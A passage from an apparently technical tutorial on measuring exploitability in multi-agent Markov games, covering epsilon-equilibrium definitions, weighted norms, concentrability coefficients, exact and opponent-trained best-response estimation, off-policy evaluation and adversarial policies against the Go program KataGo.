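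- $\pi$ is an ε-stationary Nash equilibrium if $\max_i\delta_i(\mu)\le\varepsilon$;
- $\pi$ is an ε-perfect Nash equilibrium if $\max_{i,s}\delta_i(s)\le\varepsilon$.

The names are slightly misleading, since the policy is stationary in both cases. Only the perfect version requires small gains from states where play does not begin. Every perfect ε-equilibrium is also a stationary one with the same $\varepsilon$, because an average never exceeds the largest entry. In the example, the tested policy is a stationary equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0$ if play starts at A, but a perfect equilibrium only with $\varepsilon\ge2$. (On Daskalakis and colleagues' normalised scale, the 2 would be 0.2.)

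Papers use "ε-Nash equilibrium" in two ways. Alatur and colleagues measure gains from the start distribution. Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, use the perfect version, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from any state.

### Why the gain from A can be 0

The flaw at B does not affect the gains from A because neither player can reach B alone. A deviation gain is measured by changing one player's policy at a time, so it cannot include a profit that depends on both players changing theirs. If the row player enters with probability $x$, the column player's gain from A becomes $1.8x$, which grows with $x$ even though row's play at B stays the same.

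A gain available at a state may also not count toward exploitability from the start, even when one player can reach that state alone. Suppose a new firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent chooses between a price war, which costs each firm 1, and sharing the market, which earns each firm 1. The incumbent's policy is to start a price war after entry, and the new firm's is to stay out. From the start, neither can gain by deviating. But after entry, the incumbent could gain 2 by sharing the market. The new firm can reach this state by entering, but it would lose 1, and only the incumbent could gain there.

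In Go, by contrast, the attackers reached the ring-shaped groups against KataGo by changing only their own moves, so their wins count toward the deviation gain from the opening position, no matter how rarely such groups appear when KataGo plays itself.

If the current policies do visit a state, a small gain from the start limits the gain from that state. Suppose player $i$ keeps its policy until play first reaches $s$, at step $T$, and then switches to a best response. This raises its value by $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\,\delta_i(s)$, where $\gamma^T$ counts as 0 if play never reaches $s$. The steps from $T$ onwards carry a share $\gamma^T$ of the total discounted time, so the occupancy $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$. A best response does at least as well as this delayed switch, which gives

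$$\delta_i(s)\;\le\;\frac{\delta_i(\mu)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\quad\text{whenever } d^\pi_\mu(s)>0.$$

If both players enter with probability 0.1, B has an occupancy of 0.009 and the column player's gain from A is 0.18. The bound on its gain from B is 20, although the true gain is 2. The bound is loose because it is calculated with the column player's own low entry probability, although that player would do better to enter every time.

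Some papers rule out this problem by assumption. Alatur and colleagues assume that every joint policy gives every state positive occupancy. The bound then implies that an exact equilibrium from the start distribution is an exact equilibrium from every state. Chen and colleagues assume that play can get from any state to any other under every pair of deterministic policies, which also ensures that learners keep visiting every state. The two-state game violates both assumptions, because play never reaches B if both players stay out.

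Without such an assumption, learning a perfect equilibrium may be impossible. Daskalakis and colleagues consider learners that know nothing about the rewards and transitions, and can only choose a joint policy and watch how play unfolds from the start distribution. If no joint policy can reach some state, the learners get no data about it, but a perfect equilibrium still requires the right behavior there. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore aim only for small deviation gains from the start distribution in designing their learning algorithm.

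### What a small average says about individual states

If play can start in $s$, then $\mu(s)\,\delta_i(s)\le\delta_i(\mu)$, so $\delta_i(s)\le\delta_i(\mu)/\mu(s)$. With a uniform start distribution over $S$ states, the largest gain at any one state can be $S$ times the average.

This factor helps explain a difference between two hardness results from Daskalakis and colleagues. The one described earlier applies to perfect equilibria with a constant $\varepsilon$. For gains from the start distribution, they prove PPAD-hardness only when $\varepsilon$ is as small as $c/S$, for a constant $c$. The second result follows from the first if the hard games start uniformly over their states. A policy whose average gains are at most $c/S$ then has gains of at most $c$ from every state, so finding such a policy is as hard as finding a perfect $c$-equilibrium.

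They extend the second result to a constant $\varepsilon$, but only under an unproved conjecture. Their games encode a circuit, with a few states for each gate, so that every gate computes its output correctly in a perfect equilibrium. A small average gain allows a few gates to be wrong. The conjecture is that getting most of the gates right is already hard.

A small average gain allows large gains in a few states but limits how many such states there can be. By Markov's inequality, if a player's average gain is $\varepsilon$, the states from which it could gain at least $k\varepsilon$ have total weight at most $1/k$. For example, if the average over 1,000 equally likely states is 0.01, at most 10 of them can have a gain of 1 or more.

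### Weighted norms over the whole table

Pérolat and colleagues write their definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium as a double norm:

$$\Big\|\,\big\|\delta_i(s)\big\|_{s,\infty}\Big\|_{i,\infty}\le\varepsilon.$$

The inner $L_\infty$ norm takes the largest entry in each player's row, and the outer one takes the largest of the results. To relax this, they replace both with a weighted $L_p$ norm. A policy is a weak ε-equilibrium if

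$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i\rho(i)\sum_s\mu(s)\,\delta_i(s)^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\rho(i)$ is the weight on player $i$, the weights on players sum to 1, and $p\ge1$. In this formula, $\mu$ can be any distribution over states, whether or not play starts from it. If it is the start distribution, the players have equal weights and $p=1$, then the norm is simply the mean gain from the start.

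A larger $p$ gives large entries more influence on the norm. In the example, equal weights on the two players and on A and B give each entry a weight of 1/4. The $L_1$ norm is then $\tfrac14\times2=0.5$, and the $L_2$ norm is $\sqrt{\tfrac14\times2^2}=1$. The general $L_p$ norm is $2\times4^{-1/p}$, which approaches the largest entry, 2, as $p$ grows.

| How states count | How players count | Result for the tested policy |
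|---|---|---|
| Start at A | Maximum, sum or mean | 0 |
| Worst state | Maximum | 2 |
| Worst state | Mean | 1 |
| Equal weights on A and B, $L_1$ | Equal weights, $L_1$ | 0.5 |
| Equal weights on A and B, $L_2$ | Equal weights, $L_2$ | 1 |
| Equal weights on A and B, $L_{10}$ | Equal weights, $L_{10}$ | 1.74 |

When we combine gains differently over players than over states, the order can matter. Suppose player 1 can gain only from one state and player 2 only from another, and each gain is 1. NashConv is 1 from each of these states, so its maximum over states is 1. But if we first take each player's largest gain over states and then add these gains, we get 2. The order makes no difference if we take the maximum over both players and states, or use the same $p$ for both.

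Pérolat and colleagues prefer the weak version because it suits learning from samples. An average over sampled states estimates a weighted norm, whereas the maximum may depend on a state that the sample does not contain. If a state has a weight of 0.001, a sample of 1,000 states has about a 37% chance of missing it. With rewards in $[-1,1]$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a player's gain from that state could be as large as 20. This would set the maximum to 20 but add only 0.02 to that player's weighted average.

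### The cost of converting between norms

Every perfect ε-equilibrium is a weak ε-equilibrium, since a weighted norm is at most the largest entry. The converse fails, and we can work out by how much. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so each one is at most the whole:

$$\rho(i)\,\mu(s)\,\delta_i(s)^p\le\|\delta\|_p^p,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta_i(s)\le\big(\rho(i)\,\mu(s)\big)^{-1/p}\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

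If $\rho_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the smallest weights, a weak ε-equilibrium is a perfect equilibrium with

$$\varepsilon'=\rho_{\min}^{-1/p}\,\mu_{\min}^{-1/p}\,\varepsilon.$$

Replacing the weighted norm over states with the maximum introduces the factor $\mu_{\min}^{-1/p}$, and doing the same for players introduces $\rho_{\min}^{-1/p}$. If any state has weight 0, there is no bound. In the example, both conversions are exact, since the $L_1$ norm of 0.5 times its factor of 4 and the $L_2$ norm of 1 times its factor of 2 both give 2. They are exact because all of the gain is in a single entry, which is the worst case for the inequality.

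With two players, 100 states and equal weights, the factor is 200 for $p=1$, about 14 for $p=2$ and 1.7 for $p=10$. So a larger $p$ gives a tighter bound on the worst state. But rare, large gains then dominate the norm, which makes the norm harder to estimate from a sample, as with the maximum.

Pérolat and colleagues' experiments show how much such a factor can matter. They trained neural networks on randomly generated games with 100 states, in which up to five players took turns. For each player, they divided the $L_2$ norm of its gains over all states by the $L_2$ norm of its best-response values. After training, players could improve by no more than 8% on average by this measure. If one state accounted for all of an 8% error, the gain from that state would be $0.08\times\sqrt{100}=0.8$ times the player's root-mean-square best-response value. The 8% figure doesn't rule out this extreme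 case.

It is much cheaper to go from a weak equilibrium to one that holds on average over $\mu$. An average is at most the $L_p$ norm with the same weights, so

$$\delta_i(\mu)\;\le\;\Big(\sum_s\mu(s)\,\delta_i(s)^p\Big)^{1/p}\;\le\;\rho(i)^{-1/p}\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

With equal weights on the players, a weak ε-equilibrium therefore has a Nash gap of at most $n^{1/p}\varepsilon$ when play starts from $\mu$. This bound does not depend on the number of states. In the example with $p=2$, the bound is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, while the actual Nash gap is 1 if play is equally likely to start at A or B.

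### Concentrability: the cost of changing the state distribution

The conversions above keep the same weights on states. Often, though, the weights themselves have to change, because the data come from one distribution and the policies will play on another. Let $\nu$ be the reference distribution, for example the distribution of states in a training set, and let $f(s)\ge0$ be some error in state $s$. If play has occupancy $d$, the average error during play is

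$$\sum_s d(s)f(s)=\sum_s\nu(s)\,\frac{d(s)}{\nu(s)}\,f(s)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d(s)}{\nu(s)}\;\sum_s\nu(s)f(s).$$

So an average error under $\nu$ bounds the average error during play, at the cost of the largest ratio between the two distributions. The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio that any joint policy can produce when play starts from $\mu$:

$$C(\mu,\nu)=\sup_\pi\,\max_s\frac{d^\pi_\mu(s)}{\nu(s)}.$$

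For $L_p$ norms, applying the same argument to $f^p$ and taking the $p$-th root gives a factor of $C(\mu,\nu)^{1/p}$. Pérolat and colleagues use this factor to bound the weak norm by errors one can estimate from training data.

Suppose play starts at A in the example. We can ignore the end state, where every policy is equally good. The occupancy of A is always 0.1, and the occupancy of B is at most 0.9, which it reaches when both players always enter. With equal reference weights on A and B, the coefficient is $0.9/0.5=1.8$. If only 1% of the data come from B, the coefficient is 90. If the data contain no visits to B, the coefficient is infinite, and we can't infer anything about play at B from the error on the data.

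The coefficient can be very pessimistic because it allows for every joint policy. No deviation by one player from the tested policy leads to B, so the relevant ratio at B is 0 for that policy and those deviations. Pérolat and colleagues start their proof with only the current policy and each player's best response to it. They then replace these with the worst case over all policies, so the resulting constant does not depend on the policy being evaluated.

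Alatur and colleagues use the start distribution itself as the reference distribution and call the resulting coefficient the "distribution mismatch coefficient". If play always starts at A, this coefficient is infinite, since B has a start weight of 0 but can have a positive occupancy. To avoid infinite values, they also define a minimax version, which uses the reference distribution that makes the coefficient smallest. This version is at most the number of states, $S$, because occupancies are at most 1 and a uniform reference distribution gives each state a weight of $1/S$.

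We can compute the minimax version exactly. The best reference distribution weights each state in proportion to the largest occupancy any policy can give it, and the coefficient is the sum of those occupancies. In the example, they are 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.9 for the end state, so the coefficient is 1.9. This minimax coefficient is a property of the game, but someone working with an existing dataset cannot choose $\nu$ so freely.

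### Choosing a measure

The gain from the start distribution is the natural choice for an agent that always starts from the same position and keeps a fixed policy. It measures what an opponent could gain by training against that policy, and it ignores mistakes in states the opponent cannot reach. But it also depends on the other players' policies, so the flaw at B may start to matter if a new partner or opponent plays differently at A. A row player that stays out at A loses nothing from its bad play at B, but if it enters once by accident against an opponent that always enters, it could reach B.

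Taking the maximum deviation gain over states is safer when an agent may take over in the middle of a game or its start distribution is unknown. Since $\delta_i(\mu')\le\max_s\delta_i(s)$ for every distribution $\mu'$, the guarantee of a perfect ε-equilibrium holds wherever play begins. However, one unusual state can determine the maximum even if no policy ever reaches it, and checking every state may be impossible in a large game.

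Weighted norms are a compromise, and their usefulness depends on the weights. Equal weights are reasonable for a game with 100 randomly generated states, but in chess or Go they would put almost all the weight on positions that never arise in sensible play. Weights based on the positions that the current agents reach are more relevant to their play, but they leave out states that a new opponent might seek out. One remedy is to include positions from games against trained attackers, which gives known weaknesses more weight without covering every legal position.

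The Nash gap is the right way to combine gains over players if the aim is to guarantee that no player can gain much by deviating. NashConv suits two-player zero-sum games, where it is the duality gap. In games with more players, it tends to grow with the number of players even if each player's gain stays the same. The mean gain does not grow in this way, which helps when comparing games of different sizes, but it can be small even when one player can still gain a lot.

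## Computing and estimating the exploitability of a trained policy

Each of these measures combines deviation gains, and calculating each gain requires a best-response value. We can compute that value exactly in a small game with known rules. In a game the size of Go, researchers usually train an opponent against the policy instead. The opponent's expected payoff is a lower bound on the best-response value, but the size of the gap is often hard to determine.

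### Exact computation in a known game

For a finite Markov game with known rewards and transition probabilities, the calculation has four steps.

1. Find each player's current value $V_i^\pi(s)$ by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per state.
2. For player $i$, average over the other players' actions to get the single-agent rewards $\bar r_i$ and transition probabilities $\bar P_i$.
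3. Solve the resulting decision process for player $i$'s best achievable values.
4. Subtract the current values to get the gains $\delta_i(s)$.

We then repeat steps 2 to 4 for every player.

In the two-state example, the column player's best response at B earns 0.2 per step. The Bellman equation there is $V(B)=0.2+0.9\,V(B)$, which gives the value of 2 found earlier.

A common way to solve step 3 is value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Starting from 0, column's value at B after $k$ rounds is $2(1-0.9^k)$, which is 1.30 after 10 rounds and 1.98 after 44, so stopping early understates the gain here. The remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change. After 10 rounds that bound is $9\times0.0775\approx0.70$, which equals the true error in this example.

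The number of decision processes grows only in proportion to the number of players, but step 2 can require a lot of computation. With five players and ten actions each, it has to average over 100,000 joint actions in every state.

If the policy is a neural network, we first have to turn it into a table by querying it in every situation that can arise. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) does this for agents that train partly inside a learned model of the game, then computes best responses in the real game. Using the real game matters because a policy could look hard to exploit in the learned model only because the model gets an opponent's best move wrong.

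### Why hidden information changes the calculation

In a card game, choosing the best action separately in every state would produce an opponent that can see the other player's cards. The same error can arise in the two-state example if, at B, the row player puts down its coin first, under a cover, and the column player then chooses. The game is effectively unchanged because column still doesn't know row's choice, but there is now one state where row's coin shows heads and another where it shows tails. If we let column choose the best action in each state, it wins every step and appears to gain 10 instead of 2.

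Column has to choose the same action in both positions because it cannot tell them apart. Together they form an information state, the set of histories that are consistent with everything a player has observed and done. In an information state $I$, a best response chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{h\in I} w(h)\,V(h,a),$$

where $V(h,a)$ is the player's value from taking $a$ after history $h$ and playing optimally from then on. The weight $w(h)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and other players' actions in $h$. We can leave out the player's own past actions if it remembers them, because they are then the same for every history in $I$. In the covered-coin game the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so tails earns $0.6-0.4=0.2$ per step, as before.

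The weights on the histories in an information state depend on the policy under test. If a poker player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets with every strong hand and half the weak ones, two thirds of the player's bets come from strong hands. A best response can use those odds but not the player's actual cards. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game, combining all the histories in an information state before choosing an action there.

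Computing a best response takes almost no time in a small game. Timbers and colleagues report 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. They describe the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and intractable for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$.

### Exact results for five larger games

Researchers have often reported exact exploitability only for small games such as Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games are a poor test of deep reinforcement learning because success in them depends on learning near-exact probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires strong play in a vast number of situations the agent has never seen.

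They therefore wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five larger games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves, each with two rule sets. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again under one rule set and loses the turn under the other. The five games have between 6 and 27 million information states. To save memory, the programs generate payoffs as needed instead of storing the whole game tree. One evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

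Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven learning algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), which shift a policy directly towards actions that have earned more. The others were

- NFSP, based on fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones;
- PSRO, based on double oracle, in which each new policy is a best response to an equilibrium among the earlier ones;
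- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimization;
- R-NaD, which penalises policies for moving away from a reference policy.

The study tested 50 settings for each game and algorithm, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. It then reran the five settings with the lowest average exploitability in each case, using ten new seeds per setting, for another 1,750 runs. The second round was needed because the lowest of 50 averages is partly due to luck, even if every exploitability value is exact.

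The policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, although some of its runs found exact equilibria in one version of Hex.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their comparison is conclusive. Four of their five games are quite similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each of the older families, some of which have dozens of variants. The results also depend on the settings they tried and on stopping after 10 million steps, when exploitability still seemed to be falling for every algorithm. The ranking of the algorithms is therefore much less certain than the exploitability values, which are exact for the policies they tested.

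The value of each game also affects how to read the results. In the version of Hex where players can try again, the first player can force a win, so the game value is 1, the highest possible payoff. No opponent can win more than that, so the policy's one-sided exploitability as second player is always 0. All the measured exploitability in that game comes from the policy's play as first player.

### Training an opponent

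Timbers and colleagues introduced approximate exploitability for games too large for exact computation. They freeze the policy under test, train an opponent against it with reinforcement learning and search, and use the opponent's average winnings to estimate the best-response value. Local best response, an earlier method from poker research, is similar, but it searches only a short way ahead and relies on a poker-specific rule for valuing positions. The trained opponent needs no such rule, so approximate exploitability can be used in many other games.

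The result is a lower bound. If $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy trained for player $i$, then

$$\hat\delta_i=V_i^{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)=\delta_i,$$

because the maximum includes $\hat\pi_i$ among its candidates. Suppose play starts at B and training produces a column player that shows tails 90% of the time. It earns 0.16 per step, so the estimated gain is 1.6, while the true gain is 2. If training goes badly and produces a column player that always shows heads, the estimate is −2. We can replace a negative estimate with 0, since a player can always keep its current policy.

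In practice we estimate $V_i^{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}$ by playing games, which adds sampling error. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and $m$ independent games, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the measured average exceeds the true one by at most $\sqrt{2\ln 20/m}$, or about 0.008 for 100,000 games. Subtracting this margin from the measured average gives a lower bound on the best-response value with 95% confidence. The player's current value may need estimating too, but in a two-player zero-sum game the players' current values cancel when we add their gains.

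Timbers and colleagues tested the method on policies whose exact NashConv they knew. The table shows their results for opponents that used neural networks. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The hold'em game allows only a few bet sizes.

| Policy under test | Exact NashConv | Found by the trained opponents | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
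| Leduc poker, A2C agent | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Texas hold'em, always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Texas hold'em, always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| Texas hold'em, random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

The share of a policy's exploitability that trained opponents find varies a lot, even within one game, so comparing policies by these estimates is risky. Always calling is 0.83 more exploitable than always folding, but the trained opponents found a difference of only 0.11. If they had found slightly less of the exploitability of always calling, the two policies would have been ranked in the wrong order.

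Local best response had different weaknesses. In hold'em, it found 99% of the NashConv of always calling but only 65% of that of random play. Both methods give lower bounds, so we can run both and keep the larger result for each policy.

The method is also slow. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation. Timbers and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to use it where exact computation is feasible.

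### Choosing the best of several opponents

A single training run may get stuck, so it makes sense to train several opponents and keep the best. The estimate is still a lower bound if we know each opponent's true average winnings. But if we choose the opponent with the highest measured winnings and report that same measurement, we favour opponents that were lucky in the evaluation games.

Suppose the policy under test plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, so every opponent has an expected payoff of 0. We train ten opponents and play 100 games with each. The standard error of each opponent's average payoff is about 0.08, and the highest of the ten averages is typically about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. An unexploitable policy would therefore appear to lose about 0.13 per game to the highest-scoring opponent.

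To avoid selection bias, we can choose the opponent using one set of games and measure its winnings on a fresh set. Alternatively, we can subtract a larger margin from the original measurement. With ten opponents and 100,000 games each, the 95% margin rises only from 0.008 to 0.010, so selection matters little in an evaluation that large. Estimates of the Nash gap have a similar bias because they take the largest of several noisy gains.

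An incomplete search for the best response lowers the exploitability estimate. This is partly offset by selecting the opponent with the highest evaluation score, since that score may be high by luck, but the offset is usually much smaller in a large game when each opponent is evaluated over many matches.

### A protocol with a fixed search budget

Holeček and Lisý use a protocol of this kind for 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Battleship on a 5×5 board, two games where they cannot compute NashConv exactly. They freeze a trained policy and, for each seat, train ten opponents from different random seeds for 3,000 gradient steps each. Every opponent then plays 100,000 games. They take the best result as the estimate for that seat and add the two seats' estimates to approximate NashConv.

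In Goofspiel, R-NaD alone reached an average exploitability of 0.356 over ten training runs, and R-NaD inside the learned game model reached 0.168. The results varied a lot between runs, but the difference between the averages is more than three times its standard error. Head-to-head win rates, however, showed no difference.

Averaging over the ten trained opponents instead of taking the best one lowers the exploitability estimate from 0.168 to 0.093. For the best Battleship policy, the estimate falls from 0.817 to 0.612. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, luck in the evaluation games could explain a difference of only about 0.01. Most of the variation therefore comes from the opponents' training, which suggests that more seeds or longer training would raise the estimates.

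Holeček and Lisý also check for failed searches. They flag a result if the trained opponent earns less than the policy it replaces, since a best response could never do worse. No result based on the best opponent fails this check, but one result based on averaging fails it in two of the ten training runs. The check is useful but weak, because an opponent that gains 0.01 passes even if a best response would gain 1.

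They describe their values as lower bounds that should be compared only with values obtained using the same budget. This rule is sensible but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking because, as the poker results show, the same search method can find nearly all of one policy's exploitability and much less of another's. A training method could score well on this measure by producing policies whose weaknesses are merely harder to find.

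### Very large populations

In a mean-field game, we can estimate exploitability by training a single deviating agent. We first simulate the population under the policy $\pi$ and record its distribution at every step. We then hold that distribution fixed and train the agent to maximize its reward. The agent's reward minus the reward from following $\pi$ is a lower bound on the exploitability of $\pi$, apart from errors in the simulation.

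Those errors depend on the number of simulated agents. In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma from earlier, exploitability equals the share of cooperators. If each agent cooperates with probability 0.3, a simulation of 100 agents estimates this share with a standard error of about 0.046. With 10,000 agents, the standard error is about 0.0046.

In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) train a planner for large populations from recorded data and prove that the resulting policy is an approximate mean-field equilibrium, with a bound that has the same $1/\sqrt N$ dependence on the number of agents $N$. The proof is needed because training aims at high average reward, which doesn't guarantee low exploitability. The theorem relies on assumptions about how smoothly rewards and transitions change. The rate alone doesn't give a particular policy's exploitability, and computing that still requires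 solving the deviating agent's problem.

### Estimation from logged data

Training an opponent requires playing the game many more times. When this is costly or risky, we may have only records of past play. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2021) estimates exploitability from such records. The data come from $n$ games of $T$ steps between two players with fixed policies $\pi^b_1$ and $\pi^b_2$.

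The first task is to estimate the value of a different pair of policies from the same data. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policies would choose more often:

$$\hat V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{games}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t\,r_t,\qquad \rho_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_1(a_{1,k}\mid s_k)\,\pi_2(a_{2,k}\mid s_k)}{\pi_1^b(a_{1,k}\mid s_k)\,\pi_2^b(a_{2,k}\mid s_k)}.$$

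The estimated exploitability, here the duality gap, is then

$$\max_{\pi_1'\in\Pi_1}\hat V_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'\in\Pi_2}\hat V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2'),$$

where $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are the sets of deviations under consideration.

The weights $\rho_t$ can vary widely. Suppose the column player chose heads or tails with equal probability in the recorded games, and we want to evaluate a deviation to always choosing tails. Each recorded tails doubles the weight, and the first heads reduces it to 0. After ten steps, about one game in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,024.

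Abe and Kaneko therefore combine the weights with a fitted estimate of each action's value, and use the weighted data only to correct the estimate's errors. Their doubly robust estimator still uses the products $\rho_t$. Their double reinforcement learning estimator replaces these products with how often the new policy reaches each state and joint action at step $t$, divided by how often the old policy does. Under their assumptions, the error of both estimators shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

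One of these assumptions is overlap, which requires the ratio of new to old action probabilities to stay below some constant, so the data must include every action that a deviation might use. The two-state example violates this if the data come from the tested policy starting at A. Both players always stay out, so no recorded game shows what happens when column enters alone. The true gain from A is 0, but the records would be the same if entering alone gave column a payoff of 1. The policy is an exact equilibrium, but data from its own games are not enough to establish this.

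If $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are small, they may leave out the true best responses, so the estimate tends to be too low. With larger sets, the maximum is more likely to pick a deviation that only looks good because of noise in the data, and Abe and Kaneko's error bound grows with the complexity of the sets. The estimate is therefore not a reliable lower bound on exploitability, unlike one obtained by evaluating an opponent on fresh games.

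The experiments show how quickly estimation gets harder. In one round of rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 recorded games, the doubly robust estimator had a typical error of about $10^{-9}$, presumably because the payoffs are fixed and can be read exactly from the data once every pair of choices has appeared. In a two-round version, the result of the first round determines the payoffs in the second, which can be as large as 50. There, the doubly robust estimator had an error of 4.3, compared with 15.5 for importance sampling.

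They also used the estimates to choose among candidate policies. With 250 recorded games of the two-round version, the policies selected with the best estimator had an average exploitability of 19.4, compared with 39.6 for the policies that produced the data. For a small soccer game, they compared win rates instead because they found exploitability too difficult to calculate accurately.

### Superhuman Go programs

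Go programs are a demanding test for trained opponents because exact computation is infeasible and the programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* presents its attacks on KataGo as lower bounds on exploitability. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the adversary plays each colour equally often, a win rate of $w$ gives it an average payoff of $2w-1$. This payoff is a lower bound on half the duality gap, and half the gap is at most 1.

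The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained against an AlphaZero-style agent also won through end-of-game scoring, with dead stones that human players would have removed still on the board. These are deviation gains under the rules the programs used, but they might disappear under the rules people use.

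The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and trained a second adversary, which learned to exploit the weakness involving ring-shaped groups. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The following table shows its results and those of later versions of the attack. A visit is one step of the search that KataGo runs before each move. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 network is already much stronger than the best human players.

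| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, patched | No search | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2022, patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 0 |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |

KataGo plays a different policy at each search setting, so an exploitability estimate applies only to the setting tested. More search made the adversaries win less often, but the original attack still worked even at 10 million visits.

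The later rows come from a contest between attackers and KataGo's developers, who began training it on positions from the attacks. With this training, KataGo's May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original ring adversary, even without search, according to the attackers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, reports a 27% win rate at 65,536 visits. It also describes a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no apparent reason.

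In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from these newer attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They conclude that training on attacks makes new ones harder to find, but that KataGo's training on them, at its current scale, has not removed the weakness.

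The way an adversary predicts its victim's moves can also greatly affect the estimate. The early-passing adversary won 88% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits when its search fully simulated KataGo's search, but only 15% when it assumed that KataGo would play without search. The lower bound would be 0.76 in the first case and 0 in the second, for the same trained network and the same victim. Full simulation is more accurate, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits its victim uses.

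In games like Go and chess, where nothing is hidden, an opponent that finds one winning line against a deterministic program can repeat it in every game. As Timbers and colleagues point out, this makes a strong chess program with one such flaw exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* likewise reports how much training its adversaries needed, alongside their win rates. This helps to distinguish an exploit that takes little training to find from a better Go player, which would also give a valid lower bound on exploitability.

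### When the search finds nothing

Training opponents against a policy can establish a lower bound on its exploitability but not an upper bound, because exploitability is defined as a maximum over all opponents, including those nobody has trained. A policy may therefore be exploitable even if the search finds no opponent that succeeds against it.

Timbers and colleagues' chess experiments show that an attempt to exploit an agent can fail even when the agent is weak. Their method could exploit an AlphaZero-style agent early in its training, after 50,000 batches of data, but not after 100,000 or more. The agent still could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5 with search, or even at level 0 without it. They think the opponent trained to exploit the agent failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The attackers of KataGo avoided this problem by training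 first against an earlier, weaker version of the program and gradually moving to stronger ones.

Beating a known exploiter is even weaker evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. KataGo learned to handle the original ring adversary, but later adversaries used the same basic idea to beat newer networks, even when those networks searched with 65,536 visits per move.

How much we should learn from a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a policy has a serious weakness. A failed search lowers that probability to about 17% if the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would find one 20% of the time. Ten failed searches are stronger evidence than one, but the extra searches add less if they differ only in their random seeds, because they may all miss the same kinds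 of weakness.

We can estimate a search's chance of finding a weakness by running it on policies with known weaknesses, such as policies in small games where exploitability can be computed exactly, simple poker strategies like those Timbers and colleagues tested, or older KataGo networks that other attacks have beaten. If the search fails against a new policy, that is weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, unless the search found most of the known weaknesses with the same budget. Even then, the nature of the evidence is limited to weaknesses similar to the known ones.

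## Why a policy close to an equilibrium is hard to exploit

Training opponents against a policy gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. We can get an upper bound if we know an equilibrium close to the policy. If every player chooses its actions with nearly the equilibrium probabilities in every state, no player can gain much by deviating. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows, because the standard bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

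### Measuring the distance between policies

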